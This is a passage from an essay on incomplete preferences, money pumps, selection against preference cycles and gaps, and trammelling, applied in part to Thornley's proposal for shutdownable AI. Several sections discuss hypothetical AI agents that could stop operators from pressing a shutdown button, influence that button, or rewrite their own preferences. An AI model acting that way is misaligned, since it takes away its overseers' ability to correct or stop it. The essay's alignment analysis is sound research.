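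*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains Petersen's theorem that agents following DSM avoid dominated plans. In a tree the agent knows, without chance events, it can reach every outcome that passes the Strong Maximality test and no others. If its preferences are transitive, it starts by picking a plan whose outcome no other available outcome beats. Moving along the tree only removes options, so none of the remaining outcomes can beat the planned one, and the agent can always carry on as planned. It may also switch plans, but DSM's condition about earlier plans stops it from switching to anything worse than what it could have had.

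Chance events make the proof harder, because an agent that reasons backwards has to predict its own later choices, and it can't do so where it has no preference. Petersen uses a procedure Rabinowicz suggested in 1995. The agent splits the problem into copies, one for each option it might choose at the uncertain point, solves each copy, and picks its favourite solution. An agent using this procedure can still end up with a dominated outcome if it follows only Strong Maximality, but not if it follows DSM, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof assumes the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree.

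The theorem covers missed gains as well as losses, so it answers the objection from the sweetening tree. Petersen also lists a paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

### When the agent does not know the tree

Wentworth's objection to the Caprice rule was that real agents don't know which trades they will be able to make. Someone who trades mushroom for anchovy may not know whether anyone will offer pepperoni. He suspected that such rules work mainly because small decision trees are a poor model of the world.

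If the agent can assign probabilities to later offers, the rule still works. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it will be offered A+ after taking B, and that it would then take A+ with probability p. Taking B amounts to a lottery that gives A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. The agent compares this lottery with A and takes whichever it prefers. If it prefers neither, neither choice is dominated. Thornley thinks this extends to trees of any complexity, and Petersen's theorems set no limit on a tree's size.

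The rule does get harder to follow as the number of offers grows. Three hundred offers that an agent can accept or refuse make about 10^90 possible sequences, too many for any agent to compare one by one. But agents with complete preferences also have to plan. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a neighbourhood full of vegetarians who will trade away sausage pizza for mushroom. Someone there who likes sausage best is better off accepting a mushroom pizza, even in exchange for one he prefers to mushroom, because he can then trade it for sausage. He has to think ahead to see this.

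If an offer comes as a complete surprise, memory is enough to protect the agent in the souring tree, for the reason given above. In the sweetening tree, however, an agent that doesn't expect A+ may keep A and miss it. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Complete preferences don't fix the problem. An agent that is indifferent between A and B misses A+ as often as one with a gap, and an agent that slightly prefers A to B misses it every time. Selection would favour agents that happened to prefer B, but only as long as choosing B kept leading to offers of sweetened versions of A.

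Petersen also considers an agent that discovers a decision tree is longer than it thought. If the extra branches contain only outcomes the agent already knew about, it still reaches an undominated outcome. If they contain new outcomes, it may have already chosen the wrong branch, but so may an agent with complete preferences. For these cases he extends DSM so that the agent never picks an outcome if it knew earlier that it could have had a better one. He has not worked out what happens when such discoveries combine with chance events.

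### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson accepts that the souring tree doesn't force anyone to lose. But he considers it irrational to go on and then take A−, because the agent ends up with something worse than the A she could have kept. At least one of her choices must therefore have been irrational. It can't have been the second, because by then A was gone and she didn't prefer B to A−, so it was the first. The rationality of her first choice can't depend on what she does later, so going on was irrational even if she then took B. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent should keep A when going on might leave it with something worse than A and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

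Precaution is enough in both trees. In the sweetening tree it tells the agent to take B, since going on might bring A+ and can't bring anything worse than A. It fails when both branches are risky, for example when one leads to A− or B and the other leads to A or B−, where B− is B with a dollar less. On either branch, an agent that chooses carelessly at the end may pay for something it could have had for free on the other. Gustafsson doesn't think a trader could make money this way, because the trader might end up only swapping one good for another.

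In his main example, the agent's own precaution works against it. The agent holds A and has a preference gap between A and B that remains when either option gains or loses a dollar or two. The trader makes up to four offers, and the trading ends when the agent accepts one. A−− is A with $2 less.

| Offer | Trader offers for A | Outcome if it accepts | Outcome if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
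| Fourth | B− | B− | A | Either |
| Third | B | B | A or B− | Accept |
| Second | A−− | A−− | B | Either |
| First | A− | A− | A−− or B | Accept |

At the third offer, refusing might leave the agent with B− and can't leave it with anything it prefers to B, so it would accept. At the first offer, refusing might leave it with A−− and can't leave it with anything it prefers to A−, so it pays a dollar immediately, although it could have kept A by refusing four times. This pump is forcing for a cautious agent that considers only the options it can still reach.

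An agent that follows the Caprice rule breaks the chain at the fourth offer. It has already turned down B, so it won't take B−, and it keeps A. At the third offer it can take B, or refuse it and end up with A. At the second it refuses A−− because it has already turned down A−. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B. The narrow wording of the rule causes trouble again, because the agent has turned down nothing yet and the rule doesn't stop it from paying the dollar. Precaution does stop it, since refusing might lead to A and can't lead to anything worse than A−. Under the whole-plan version or DSM, the agent rejects A− immediately.

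Gustafsson considers this reply as the last of his six accounts of resolute choice. On this account, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and has now reached the fourth offer. Its only reason for not planning to take B− was that B was better, and B is no longer available. Since it doesn't prefer A to B−, he sees nothing irrational about taking B−. He also rejects the suggestion that an agent could safely go on in the souring tree if it was certain that its tie-breaking habit would lead it to B, because he thinks breaking the habit at that point wouldn't be irrational either.

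He may be right that such an agent could deviate from the Caprice rule without being irrational. But as with resolute agents, selection depends on what the agent does, and the agent can follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it.

### The conditions for a loss

An agent with transitive strict preferences loses something through its gaps, by its own standards, when all of these conditions hold:

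- It faces a sequence of choices in which it can give up one version of an option, or settle for it, while a better or worse version lies on another branch. In a single choice it only has to avoid options that another one beats.
- The difference between the versions fits inside the gap. If accountancy paid so little that the job-seeker preferred clowning, nobody could lead her from clowning back to it. A globally incomplete preference has no such limit, so a careless agent could lose any amount.
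- It ignores options it has already turned down (in the souring tree), or it doesn't foresee and plan for a better version that comes later (in the sweetening tree).

A gap can also put an agent at a disadvantage without any such sequence, if selection favors one option over another and the agent doesn't rank them. The job-seeker who becomes a clown earns $20,000 a year less than she would have as an accountant. She hasn't followed a dominated strategy, because she doesn't prefer the accountancy job, but selection for salary would still disfavor her.

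## How much faster would selection remove cycles than gaps?

The simple model below turns the losses from the last two sections into speeds of selection. It is an original illustration, not an estimate from data.

Take a population in which some agents have a costly flaw and their rivals have none. In every round each agent makes many choices, and a fraction of these, the exposure rate, are situations that exploit the flaw. Each group then multiplies by e^(strength × payoff), where payoff is the group's average per choice and the strength of selection measures how sharply growth responds to it. If p is the flawed agents' share, the ratio p/(1 − p) shrinks every round by a factor of e^(−s), where

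```
s = strength of selection × exposure rate × expected loss per exposure
```

The natural logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, therefore falls by s every round. It is 0 at a share of 50% and about −4.6 at 1%, so the flawed agents take about 4.6/s rounds to fall from 50% to 1%.

Suppose the strength of selection is 1, one choice in a hundred exposes the flaw, and the trader's fee and the souring are both $1.

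| Agent | Situation | Expected loss per exposure | s | Rounds from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, takes each offer on its own | One lap of the basic pump | 3 | 0.03 | 153 |
| Cyclic preferences, reasons backwards | Pump with advance payment | 1 | 0.01 | 460 |
| Preference gap, flips a coin at both choices | Souring tree | 1/4 | 0.0025 | 1,840 |
| Preference gap, follows the Caprice rule | Souring tree | 0 | 0 | Never |

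The careless agent with a gap lasts twelve times as long as the agent that goes round the cycle. A factor of three comes from the three fees in each lap, and a factor of four comes from the coin, which leads to the soured option only one time in four. The careless agent lasts only four times as long as a cyclic agent with foresight.

The 1,840 rounds are the time selection takes to remove careless choice, not gaps. The rival that takes over might have complete preferences, or it might have the same gaps and follow the Caprice rule. Both lose nothing in the souring tree, so selection there favors neither.

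### Rare losses and sudden ones

The exposure rate multiplies both losses, so it changes both speeds but not their ratio. If one choice in ten thousand exposes the flaw, the agent with a cycle takes about 15,300 rounds to fall to 1%, and the careless agent with a gap takes about 184,000.

Low speeds matter because real populations are finite. In a population of N agents, chance swamps any disadvantage much smaller than about 1/N. Among a hundred agents, the cycle's 0.03 is large enough for selection to act on reliably, but the coin-flipper's 0.0025 is not, and its share would drift almost as if it lost nothing. (Drift also qualifies the "never" in the table, since a share that selection ignores can still wander to zero.)

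No published model seems to compare how fast selection removes cycles and gaps, and models of selection on decision-making mostly concern other traits. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated fifteen strategies that combined three attitudes to risk with five ways of weighing probabilities. Groups reproduced in proportion to their winnings over 100 generations, in 10,000 simulated environments. Only two strategies survived, one risk-neutral and one risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu suggest that these coexisted because they valued the options so similarly that neither had a clear advantage. Every agent scored its options on a single scale, so none had a cycle or a gap, but the result fits the point that selection is slow to separate agents whose payoffs are close.

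The ratio of twelve also depends on the assumption that a $3 loss does three times as much harm as a $1 loss. If a developer instead retires a model after its first embarrassing failure, only the chance of losing anything matters. The cyclic agent is certain to lose and the coin-flipper has a one in four chance of losing, so the ratio drops to four.

### Repeated offers and memory

A trader who keeps coming back narrows the difference further. At $1 a swap, as in the earlier example with 300 offers, he takes half as much from a coin-flipper with no memory as from the cyclic agent. With three offers per exposure, the cyclic agent again falls to 1% in 153 rounds, but the coin-flipper now does so in only 306.

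So most of the advantage of gaps over cycles depends on memory, which an agent needs if it is to follow the Caprice rule.

Memory helps a cyclic agent too. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) describes an agent with intransitive preferences who stops trading in a good once it notices that somebody is pumping it. In the example, the agent pays $3 for one lap and nothing after that. If it meets the same pump twelve times, it loses an average of 25 cents each time, the same as the forgetful coin-flipper in the souring tree. If it meets the pump more often, its average loss is smaller.

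Memory is harder for the cyclic agent to use, though. To stop trading, it has to refuse something it strictly prefers, and it pays for another round of trades whenever a trader finds a cycle it hasn't yet learned to recognise. An agent with transitive strict preferences that follows the Caprice rule has neither problem.

### How wide the gap is

The width of a gap can also limit the damage, depending on which options get worse. Suppose the accountancy firm cuts its offer by $500 every time the job-seeker leaves, while the pay for clowning stays the same. After enough cuts she prefers clowning and stays with it. However carelessly she chooses, she can never end up in an accountancy job that pays less than the original by more than the width of her gap.

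If she instead pays the fee out of her savings, the money is gone whichever job she holds, so with each new offer she still compares two jobs that differ by a single fee. Repeated fees therefore never use up the gap, although her savings will eventually run out, or she may become poor enough that her preferences change.

The global gaps in Thornley's shutdown proposal, POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), set no such limit, even when the souring falls on the option itself. If an agent with these gaps chooses carelessly in a souring tree built from trajectories of different lengths, it loses on average a quarter of the souring, whatever size the trader picks. At a souring of $12, it loses $3 on average, as much as a cyclic agent loses in one lap at $1 a swap.

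The cyclic agent won't pay more for a swap than its preference is worth to it, so a careless agent with very wide gaps could disappear sooner than one with a cycle of weak preferences. Agents like Thornley's need a rule such as Caprice or Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) more than the undecided job-seeker does.

### Payoffs don't have gaps

So far the model has treated clowning and accountancy as equally good for an agent's survival. That can't be true at every salary, because a payoff is a single number. If clowning has the same payoff as accountancy at $60,000, it must have a lower payoff than accountancy at $60,500, yet the job-seeker has a preference gap in both comparisons.

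If she instead faces a single choice between clowning and the better accountancy offer and picks at random, she forgoes half the raise on average. This happens without a trader or a sequence of offers. The Caprice rule doesn't prevent it because she hasn't turned anything down yet, and DSM allows either job.

If the raise counts as one unit and the exposure rate stays at one in a hundred, her share falls from 50% to 1% in about 920 rounds. Plain choices like this one are probably much more common than souring trees. If they make up one choice in ten, the same fall takes about 92 rounds, which is faster than for the cycle in the table.

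Cyclic preferences can also lower an agent's payoff. Unless all the options in a cycle have equal payoffs, the agent must prefer the option with the lower payoff in at least one pair, and it takes that option every time it faces that pair. An agent with a gap between the same two options takes the worse one half the time. For the same difference in payoff, selection therefore acts only twice as fast on the cycle as on the gap.

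Selection could also change how often an agent picks each option without closing the gap. By Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that takes the better-paid job 99 times in 100 still lacks a preference, because it chooses stochastically. It forgoes on average only a hundredth of the raise, so selection against it would be fifty times weaker than against an agent that flips a fair coin. The remaining gap would be of little use to anyone who wanted it to make both choices likely.

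### Is there anyone to exploit the agent?

The model assumes an exposure rate, which for money pumps depends on someone offering the trades. Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) describes two arguments economists make from money pumps to rule out odd preferences. The first is that the trades bankrupt their victims, who then play no important role in the economy. The second is that such trades are uncommon, so the preferences behind them must be uncommon too. Laibson shows that competition among sellers can also explain the absence of these trades.

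His example is a consumer who has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. Each day she gives the present full weight and later days half weight, but on the first day she wrongly believes that tomorrow she will care equally about the last two days. A monopolist offers her about 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units instead. With logarithmic utility, she values the two plans equally.

On the second day she again gives the present extra weight and accepts 1.84 and 0.92 units for the two remaining days. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, less on every day than she started with. If arbitrageurs compete for her business, they offer better terms, and she trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on the first day and back to 3, 2 and 1 on the second.

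Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this in *Safety in Markets*. Their consumers may have any preferences that are separable over time and any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but in competitive equilibrium none of them makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own. Laibson and Yariv conclude that the absence of money pumps can't by itself distinguish standard from non-standard preferences. If so, it also isn't evidence that selection has removed the agents who could be pumped.

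The theorem concerns preferences that change over time, so it doesn't directly cover a fixed cycle among A, B and C, but part of its reasoning still applies. The dean in *Money-Pump Arguments* charges $20 for each change of contract, or $60 each time around the cycle. A rival who could arrange the same changes would charge $19, and the undercutting would continue until the fee only covered the cost of making the change.

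The agent would still pay that cost on every lap, just as Omohundro's traveller burns fuel even though nobody exploits them. If competition cuts the fee and the loss from souring from $1 to 5 cents, the cycle takes about 3,060 rounds to fall to 1%, and the coin-flipper takes about 36,800.

*Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, finds that with transaction costs, money-losing sequences of trades are plausible only if consumers are wrong about their own future behaviour. Markets therefore filter out preferences that change over time only when consumers also make that mistake.

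### Safe, but still behind

Selection depends on how agents do relative to their rivals, so protection from outright loss may not be enough. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, model sellers who charge a hidden fee that naive buyers ignore until they have to pay it. If the sellers compete and every buyer is naive, the sellers return the fee revenue through a lower advertised price, and buyers pay the same total as if they understood the contract.

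The result changes when some buyers see the fee coming and avoid it. Suppose a service costs $10 to provide, the hidden fee is $3, competition removes all profit, and half the buyers are naive. Sellers collect an average of $1.50 in fees per buyer, so they cut the advertised price to $8.50. Sophisticated buyers pay that, and naive buyers pay $11.50. The two prices depend on the mix of buyers, but naive buyers always pay $3 more. In the toy model, that disadvantage is as large as the one from going around the cycle once. A monopolist would charge everyone more, but the difference would still be $3.

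Heidhues and Kőszegi also list reasons why competition may not return the money at all. Sellers may be unable to cut the advertised price far enough, for instance because a sign-up bonus would attract people who never intend to use the product. Buyers may also be bad at comparing offers. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite Lawrence Ausubel's 1991 finding that credit-card issuers earned far more than the rest of the banking industry, although the market looked competitive. A rival also doesn't necessarily gain by warning the victims. Laibson describes a bank that exposes its competitor's hidden fees and attracts nobody, because customers who now understand the fees are better off staying with the competitor and avoiding them.

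Exploiters in real markets seem to profit more from hidden prices and faulty beliefs than from cycles. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who buy a lottery if somebody they observed did well out of it, and shows that a market can exploit them through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. The forum question *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* reports that months of searching had turned up no convincing case of someone profiting by trading a person round a cycle.

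This suggests that people with cyclic preferences seldom meet a pump, though perhaps they also notice quickly and stop trading. AI agents could meet pumps more often, because many copies of one model behave alike. A trader who finds a sequence of trades that works on one copy can try it on all the others.

### When intransitive choice pays

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate transitivity, because food on offer now may soon disappear or a better option may soon return. According to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, the best choices for some foods in their model are B over A, C over B, and A over C.

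An invented example, simpler than theirs, shows how this can happen. A forager finds two foods at a time and eats one first. The other may be gone by the time the forager finishes.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | How long it lasts if left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| B | 3 | 2 minutes | Disappears at once |
| C | 2 | 1 minute | Disappears at once |

When A and B turn up together, the forager can eat only one, so it should take A. It can also eat only one of B and C, so it should take B. But when A and C turn up together, it should eat C first, because A will still be there a minute later and it can have both. An observer who records only the first bites will see it choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

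Any transitive ranking gets at least one of these pairs wrong, and the best one loses one unit of energy in one pair. If that pair makes up one encounter in a hundred, selection at the strength used above would favor the intransitive forager and cut the transitive forager's share from 50% to 1% in about 460 rounds.

The forager's cycle is harmless because the forager is choosing more than its first bite. It ranks total energy transitively, and it takes C first only because it expects A to follow. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* makes a similar point about fruit. An animal that prefers orange to banana and banana to apple shouldn't necessarily choose orange over apple, because each fruit takes a different time to handle.

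Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found another way the same pattern can arise. In their model, an option that an animal doesn't choose can still insure it against a run of bad luck. For example, an animal might take a risk that it would otherwise avoid if a dependable source of food is within reach. What it should choose therefore depends on which other option is available.

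A cycle can harm the forager if evolution gives it a fixed habit, such as "eat C first when A is there", instead of a calculation. If an experimenter offered A or C and removed the option not chosen, the forager would take C and actually be worse off. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, note that selection acts on how well a rule performs overall, so a bad decision can be a side effect of a good rule. A cycle can survive this way as long as the situations in which it does harm are rare.

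### Losses in training

Reward-based training can have the same limitation, since it acts only on losses that occur in training and lower the reward. In the model, a program that never encounters a money pump in training has an exposure rate of zero. If a trading program is rewarded for each completed trade instead of for its final wealth, trading around a cycle raises its reward, so training reinforces that behavior.

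Training can also be slower than competition at removing the last of a flawed strategy. In the toy model, let p be the probability that a single program uses the flawed strategy instead of a sound one. Suppose training adjusts the log-odds of the two strategies directly, in the direction that raises average reward. The size of each adjustment is then proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks as the flawed strategy becomes rare. If training starts at the speeds in the first table, the cyclic strategy takes about 900 rounds to fall from 50% to 1%, and the coin-flipping strategy takes about 10,800. The ratio is still twelve, and in both cases most of the rounds go to removing the last few percent.

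Developers, unlike markets, can set the exposure rate. If they put money pumps and souring trees into half of the training situations and count every fee against the reward, both strategies disappear fifty times as fast. Without such situations, a program could keep its cycles through training and first meet a trader who exploits them after its release.

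## Can avoiding losses close the gaps anyway?

In the selection model, an agent that keeps its preference gaps and follows the Caprice rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) loses nothing in a souring tree. But under either rule, each option the agent turns down rules out others, including some it was once willing to choose. After enough choices, it might act like an agent with complete preferences, although selection never removed its gaps. This narrowing of later choices by earlier ones is called trammelling.

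### Four choices

Suppose the job-seeker can get only six jobs: accountancy at $59,500, $60,000 or $60,500, and clowning at $39,500, $40,000 or $40,500. Within each career she prefers more pay, and she has a preference gap between every accountancy job and every clowning job, which makes nine gaps. She doesn't know which offers are coming, but she can always keep the job she has. She follows the simplest form of the Caprice rule, which is never to take a job worse than one she has turned down. She starts as an accountant on $60,000.

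| Offer | Her response | Jobs the rule newly forbids | Jobs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clowning at $39,500 | Accepts, turning down accountancy at $60,000 | Accountancy at $59,500 | 5 |
| Accountancy at $60,500 | Refuses | Accountancy at $60,000 | 4 |
| Clowning at $40,500 | Accepts, because it is a raise | None | 4 |
| Accountancy at $60,500 | Accepts, turning down clowning at $40,500 | Clowning at $39,500 and $40,000 | 2 |

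None of these choices goes against her preferences. But she will now refuse clowning at $40,000 every time, although at the start she might have taken it over any of the accountancy jobs. Her behaviour towards the six jobs fits a complete ranking, with the best-paid job in each career tied at the top and the other four below. Only one of the nine gaps, the one between the two best-paid jobs, can still make her choice unpredictable.

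How quickly this happens depends on how good the rejected options are. If each career had a hundred salaries, turning down the best-paid job in each would forbid all the others, while turning down the worst-paid jobs would forbid none. Thornley accepts that an agent following the Caprice rule moves towards complete preferences over time, but adds that it gets there only after facing a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

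### How far trammelling can go

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen asks whether agents that follow DSM eventually behave as if their preferences were complete (trammelling). His answer depends on what the agent knows about its decision tree. He argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the tree, or can at least assign probabilities to every form it might take.

This part of his case, written with Eric Chen, is a conceptual argument, not a theorem. It relies on Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. Petersen and Chen imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it was free to pick either at the start,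 and walking towards the hay doesn't mean it has come to prefer hay.

The job-seeker's case is different because she keeps getting offers she had never considered. Petersen proves theorems about such cases, but only for trees without chance events. No trammelling occurs if the new branches contain only options the agent had already considered, but it can occur if they contain new ones. For example, an agent that turned down A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A− will reliably keep B, even though it has no preference between B and A−.

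Petersen also proves a limit for options that fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, its choice between the best options of the different classes stays arbitrary. The six jobs form two such classes, and the two jobs left at the end of the table are the best of each, so the job-seeker has gone as far towards complete preferences as the theorem allows.

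The theorem assumes that comparability is transitive, which holds for the six jobs but not for careers in general. The job-seeker can compare accountancy at $60,000 with accountancy at $560,000, and accountancy at $560,000 with clowning at $40,000, but not accountancy at $60,000 with clowning at $40,000. So the limit doesn't cover local gaps like hers. It fits the global gaps of Thornley's shutdown proposal better, since there the agent compares only trajectories of the same length.

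Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the gaps between the best options stay open. The gaps between lesser options may all have closed in practice, as eight of the job-seeker's nine gaps did. Petersen concludes that gaps will never close completely, and that the question is whether they close "in a way that matters".

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth was not satisfied with the argument about known trees. He pictured a DSM agent choosing among several acceptable plans when it is switched on, then behaving as though it had complete preferences that fit the chosen plan. He thought all the trammelling therefore happens at the start, even though nobody knows beforehand which plan the agent will pick.

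Wentworth was thinking of shutdown. Suppose one acceptable plan ends with someone pressing the shutdown button and another ends with nobody pressing it. If the agent picks one of these plans and makes sure it happens, it will either get the button pressed or stop its operators from pressing it. For shutdown, he saw no use in distinguishing what the agent must choose from what it does choose.

Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. Suppose an agent chooses B when A, A+ and B are all available. If it strictly preferred B to A+, it would choose B again the next time it faced the same options, but an agent with a preference gap might take A+. He agreed that it isn't enough for several plans to be acceptable, and said that the other conditions in Thornley's proposal must determine how the agent picks among them. The gap is meant to ensure that the agent sees nothing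 to gain from shifting probability from one shutdown time to another.

The two then narrowed their disagreement. Wentworth suggested looking at what the agent spends resources on. A shutdownable agent should not spend them to get the button pressed or to prevent it, but should still spend them to improve what happens whether or not it is pressed. No agent with complete preferences behaves this way across enough pairs of outcomes, so this behaviour implies a preference gap. Wentworth wanted to know whether trammelling would close that gap in a capable agent. Petersen thought his results gave reason for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed DSM and also met Thornley's other conditions.

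### A contract between subagents

Trammelling closes gaps as a side effect of avoiding losses. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* describes a more deliberate process, in which an agent closes its gaps because it would gain by doing so. They treat an agent with gaps as a group of subagents with vetoes, like John and David with their shared pizza.

To see what they could gain, suppose they start with cheese and get three offers in turn, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The utilities below are Wentworth and Lorell's, and the chances follow from the assumed offers.

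| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Chance of ending with it, no contract | Chance with a fixed contract | Chance with a randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

Under the fixed contract, John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

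Both gain on average, but John gains seven times as much as David, who becomes less likely to get the anchovy he loves. Wentworth and Lorell point out that David could lose with a different mix of offers, so they add a random draw at the signing. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of two thirds. The chance of anchovy is then the same as before, and the only change is that 3/64 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

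Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If the agent becomes more willing to switch to the third option, it ends up with that option more often, and if it becomes more willing to switch away, less often. Some combination of the two changes therefore leaves the third option's frequency the same. The agent can repeat this until no such trio remains, and one utility function can then represent its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell call the argument an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others. It assumes, among other things, that John and David agree about which offers are likely.

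The contract also has to be binding. With the same three offers, if John gives up his veto and David keeps his, David's average utility rises by 7/64 instead of 1/64, while John's falls by 5/64. John also does better by keeping his veto, whatever David does. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by breaking an agreement that benefits both. Petersen doubts that this picture fits a single agent with one incomplete set of preferences, since such an agent has no members to make a contract.

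John and David never swap a pizza for one that either likes less, and no trader makes money from them. They do miss an improvement they could have had, but this would put an agent like them at a disadvantage only if its rivals got that improvement.

If moving from mushroom to pepperoni is worth $1, the pair forgoes about 5 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for the coin-flipper in the souring tree. In the earlier selection model, at the same exposure rate of one choice in a hundred, the pair's share would take about 9,800 rounds to fall from 50% to 1%. But missing a gain doesn't require a trader looking for someone to exploit, so agents may face such situations much more often than money pumps.

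### Thornley's reply

Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a rule that lets any subagent veto a swap without looking at what might come next. An agent following the whole-plan version of the Caprice rule would swap mushroom for anchovy if it knew it could then get pepperoni. It already gets the improvement the contract was supposed to bring, so it gains nothing by signing.

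This seems right, and it also works with random offers. The agent can compare the veto policy and the randomised contract as plans before the first offer, and both John and David prefer the contract. A far-sighted agent would discard the veto policy without changing its preferences. For those three offers, though, it might then trade exactly as it would have under the contract. This won't much reassure anyone who shares Wentworth's view that the trammelling happens at the start.

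The shutdown proposal faces a related worry. An agent might be able to get a better outcome of one kind by passing through a state of another kind, as the job-seeker gets her raise by first becoming a clown. If the agent refuses, it misses a sure gain, but if it accepts, it crosses a gap on purpose, which in the shutdown case could mean influencing the button. Petersen correctly responds that DSM permits the agent to end up with either B or A+ and requires neither, but DSM does rule out settling for A at the first choice.

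Thornley argues that an agent isn't driven to complete its preferences, whether or not it can see later offers coming. If it can, it can follow the Caprice rule and miss out on nothing. If it can't, it never learns what it missed, so the miss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell note that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and suggest that this is realistic if something else, such as a designer, evolution or a training algorithm, sets the preferences beforehand. This is the important case for the question of selection, because selection can favour rivals that didn't miss a gain even if the agent never notices missing it. Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, but points out that human designers can also choose to preserve the gaps.

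He also shows that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences may not help it. In one sweetening tree, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and in its mirror image, choosing A leads to an offer of B+. If the two trees are equally common, an agent that picks A with probability p misses a gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If 60% of the trees lead to A+, always choosing B reduces the misses to 40%.

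Foresight could reduce them to zero. Selection for collecting gains should therefore favour foresight over complete preferences where both are available. But planning takes computation, and a fixed habit of choosing B may be easier for training to produce.

### Looking complete from the outside

Charlie Steiner raised a different objection in response to Thornley. An agent that avoids money pumps by remembering its past choices may have incomplete preferences internally, but from the outside it seems to value equally whichever unranked options it happened to consider first. Steiner argued that if the agent runs for long enough before anyone tests it, it will look like an agent with complete preferences.

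The job-seeker example supports his claim as long as she has only six jobs to choose from. But suppose someone offers her clowning at $41,000. If she were indifferent between accountancy at $60,500 and clowning at $40,500, she would have to take the new job. If she had a preference gap between them, she might still refuse it. An observer who predicted her behaviour from the complete ranking would sometimes be wrong.

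More generally, a few choices seldom reveal all of an agent's preferences. If an agent takes B in the souring tree, an observer learns only that it doesn't strictly prefer A or A− to B, not what it would do if offered a direct choice between A and B. Petersen adds that choices between gambles depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer would need to know one to work out the other.

But longer patterns of choices can rule out complete preferences. Thornley describes an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. If its preferences were complete and transitive, the first two trades would mean it was indifferent between A and B, so it would have to prefer B+ to A. The Caprice rule permits all three choices. Trammelling therefore leaves evidence of a gap only if the agent keeps meeting options at least as good as the ones it has turned down.

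Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. If preferring B to A− just means reliably choosing B, an agent that has turned down A now prefers B to A−. Thornley suggests a stricter definition that also requires the agent to take opportunities to make B more likely and A− less likely. An agent might reliably refuse A− without ever using resources to shift the odds, and for shutdown, that use of resources is what matters.

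### Self-modification

An agent that could rewrite its own preferences wouldn't have to wait for trammelling to close its gaps. Agents usually have a reason to protect their strict preferences. If an agent prefers X to Y and somebody offers to reverse that preference, it can foresee that it would then choose Y, which is worse by its present standards, so it will refuse.

Thornley noticed that the same reasoning doesn't protect gaps. If an agent with a gap between X and Y came to prefer X, it would choose X over Y, and it doesn't object to that choice now. He called this a serious limitation of his proposal, because an agent that is neutral about closing its gaps might close them at any time.

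The process could also be hard to reverse, because once the agent has a strict preference for X, it has a reason to protect that preference. If the agent closed a gap on just 1% of the occasions when it could, and never reopened it, the gap would have a 95% chance of closing within 300 occasions.

Closing gaps one at a time can create a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. If it comes to prefer A− to B on one occasion and B to A on another, its preferences form a cycle, which selection may remove faster than it would have removed the gaps. To complete its preferences safely, an agent has to check each new preference against all the others.

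The philosopher Tim L. Williamson argues that agents with preference gaps will often prefer to keep them. If an agent turned a gap into a preference, the new preference would affect its choices between other options, and some of those choices would look bad by its current preferences. A short version of the argument didn't convince Thornley.

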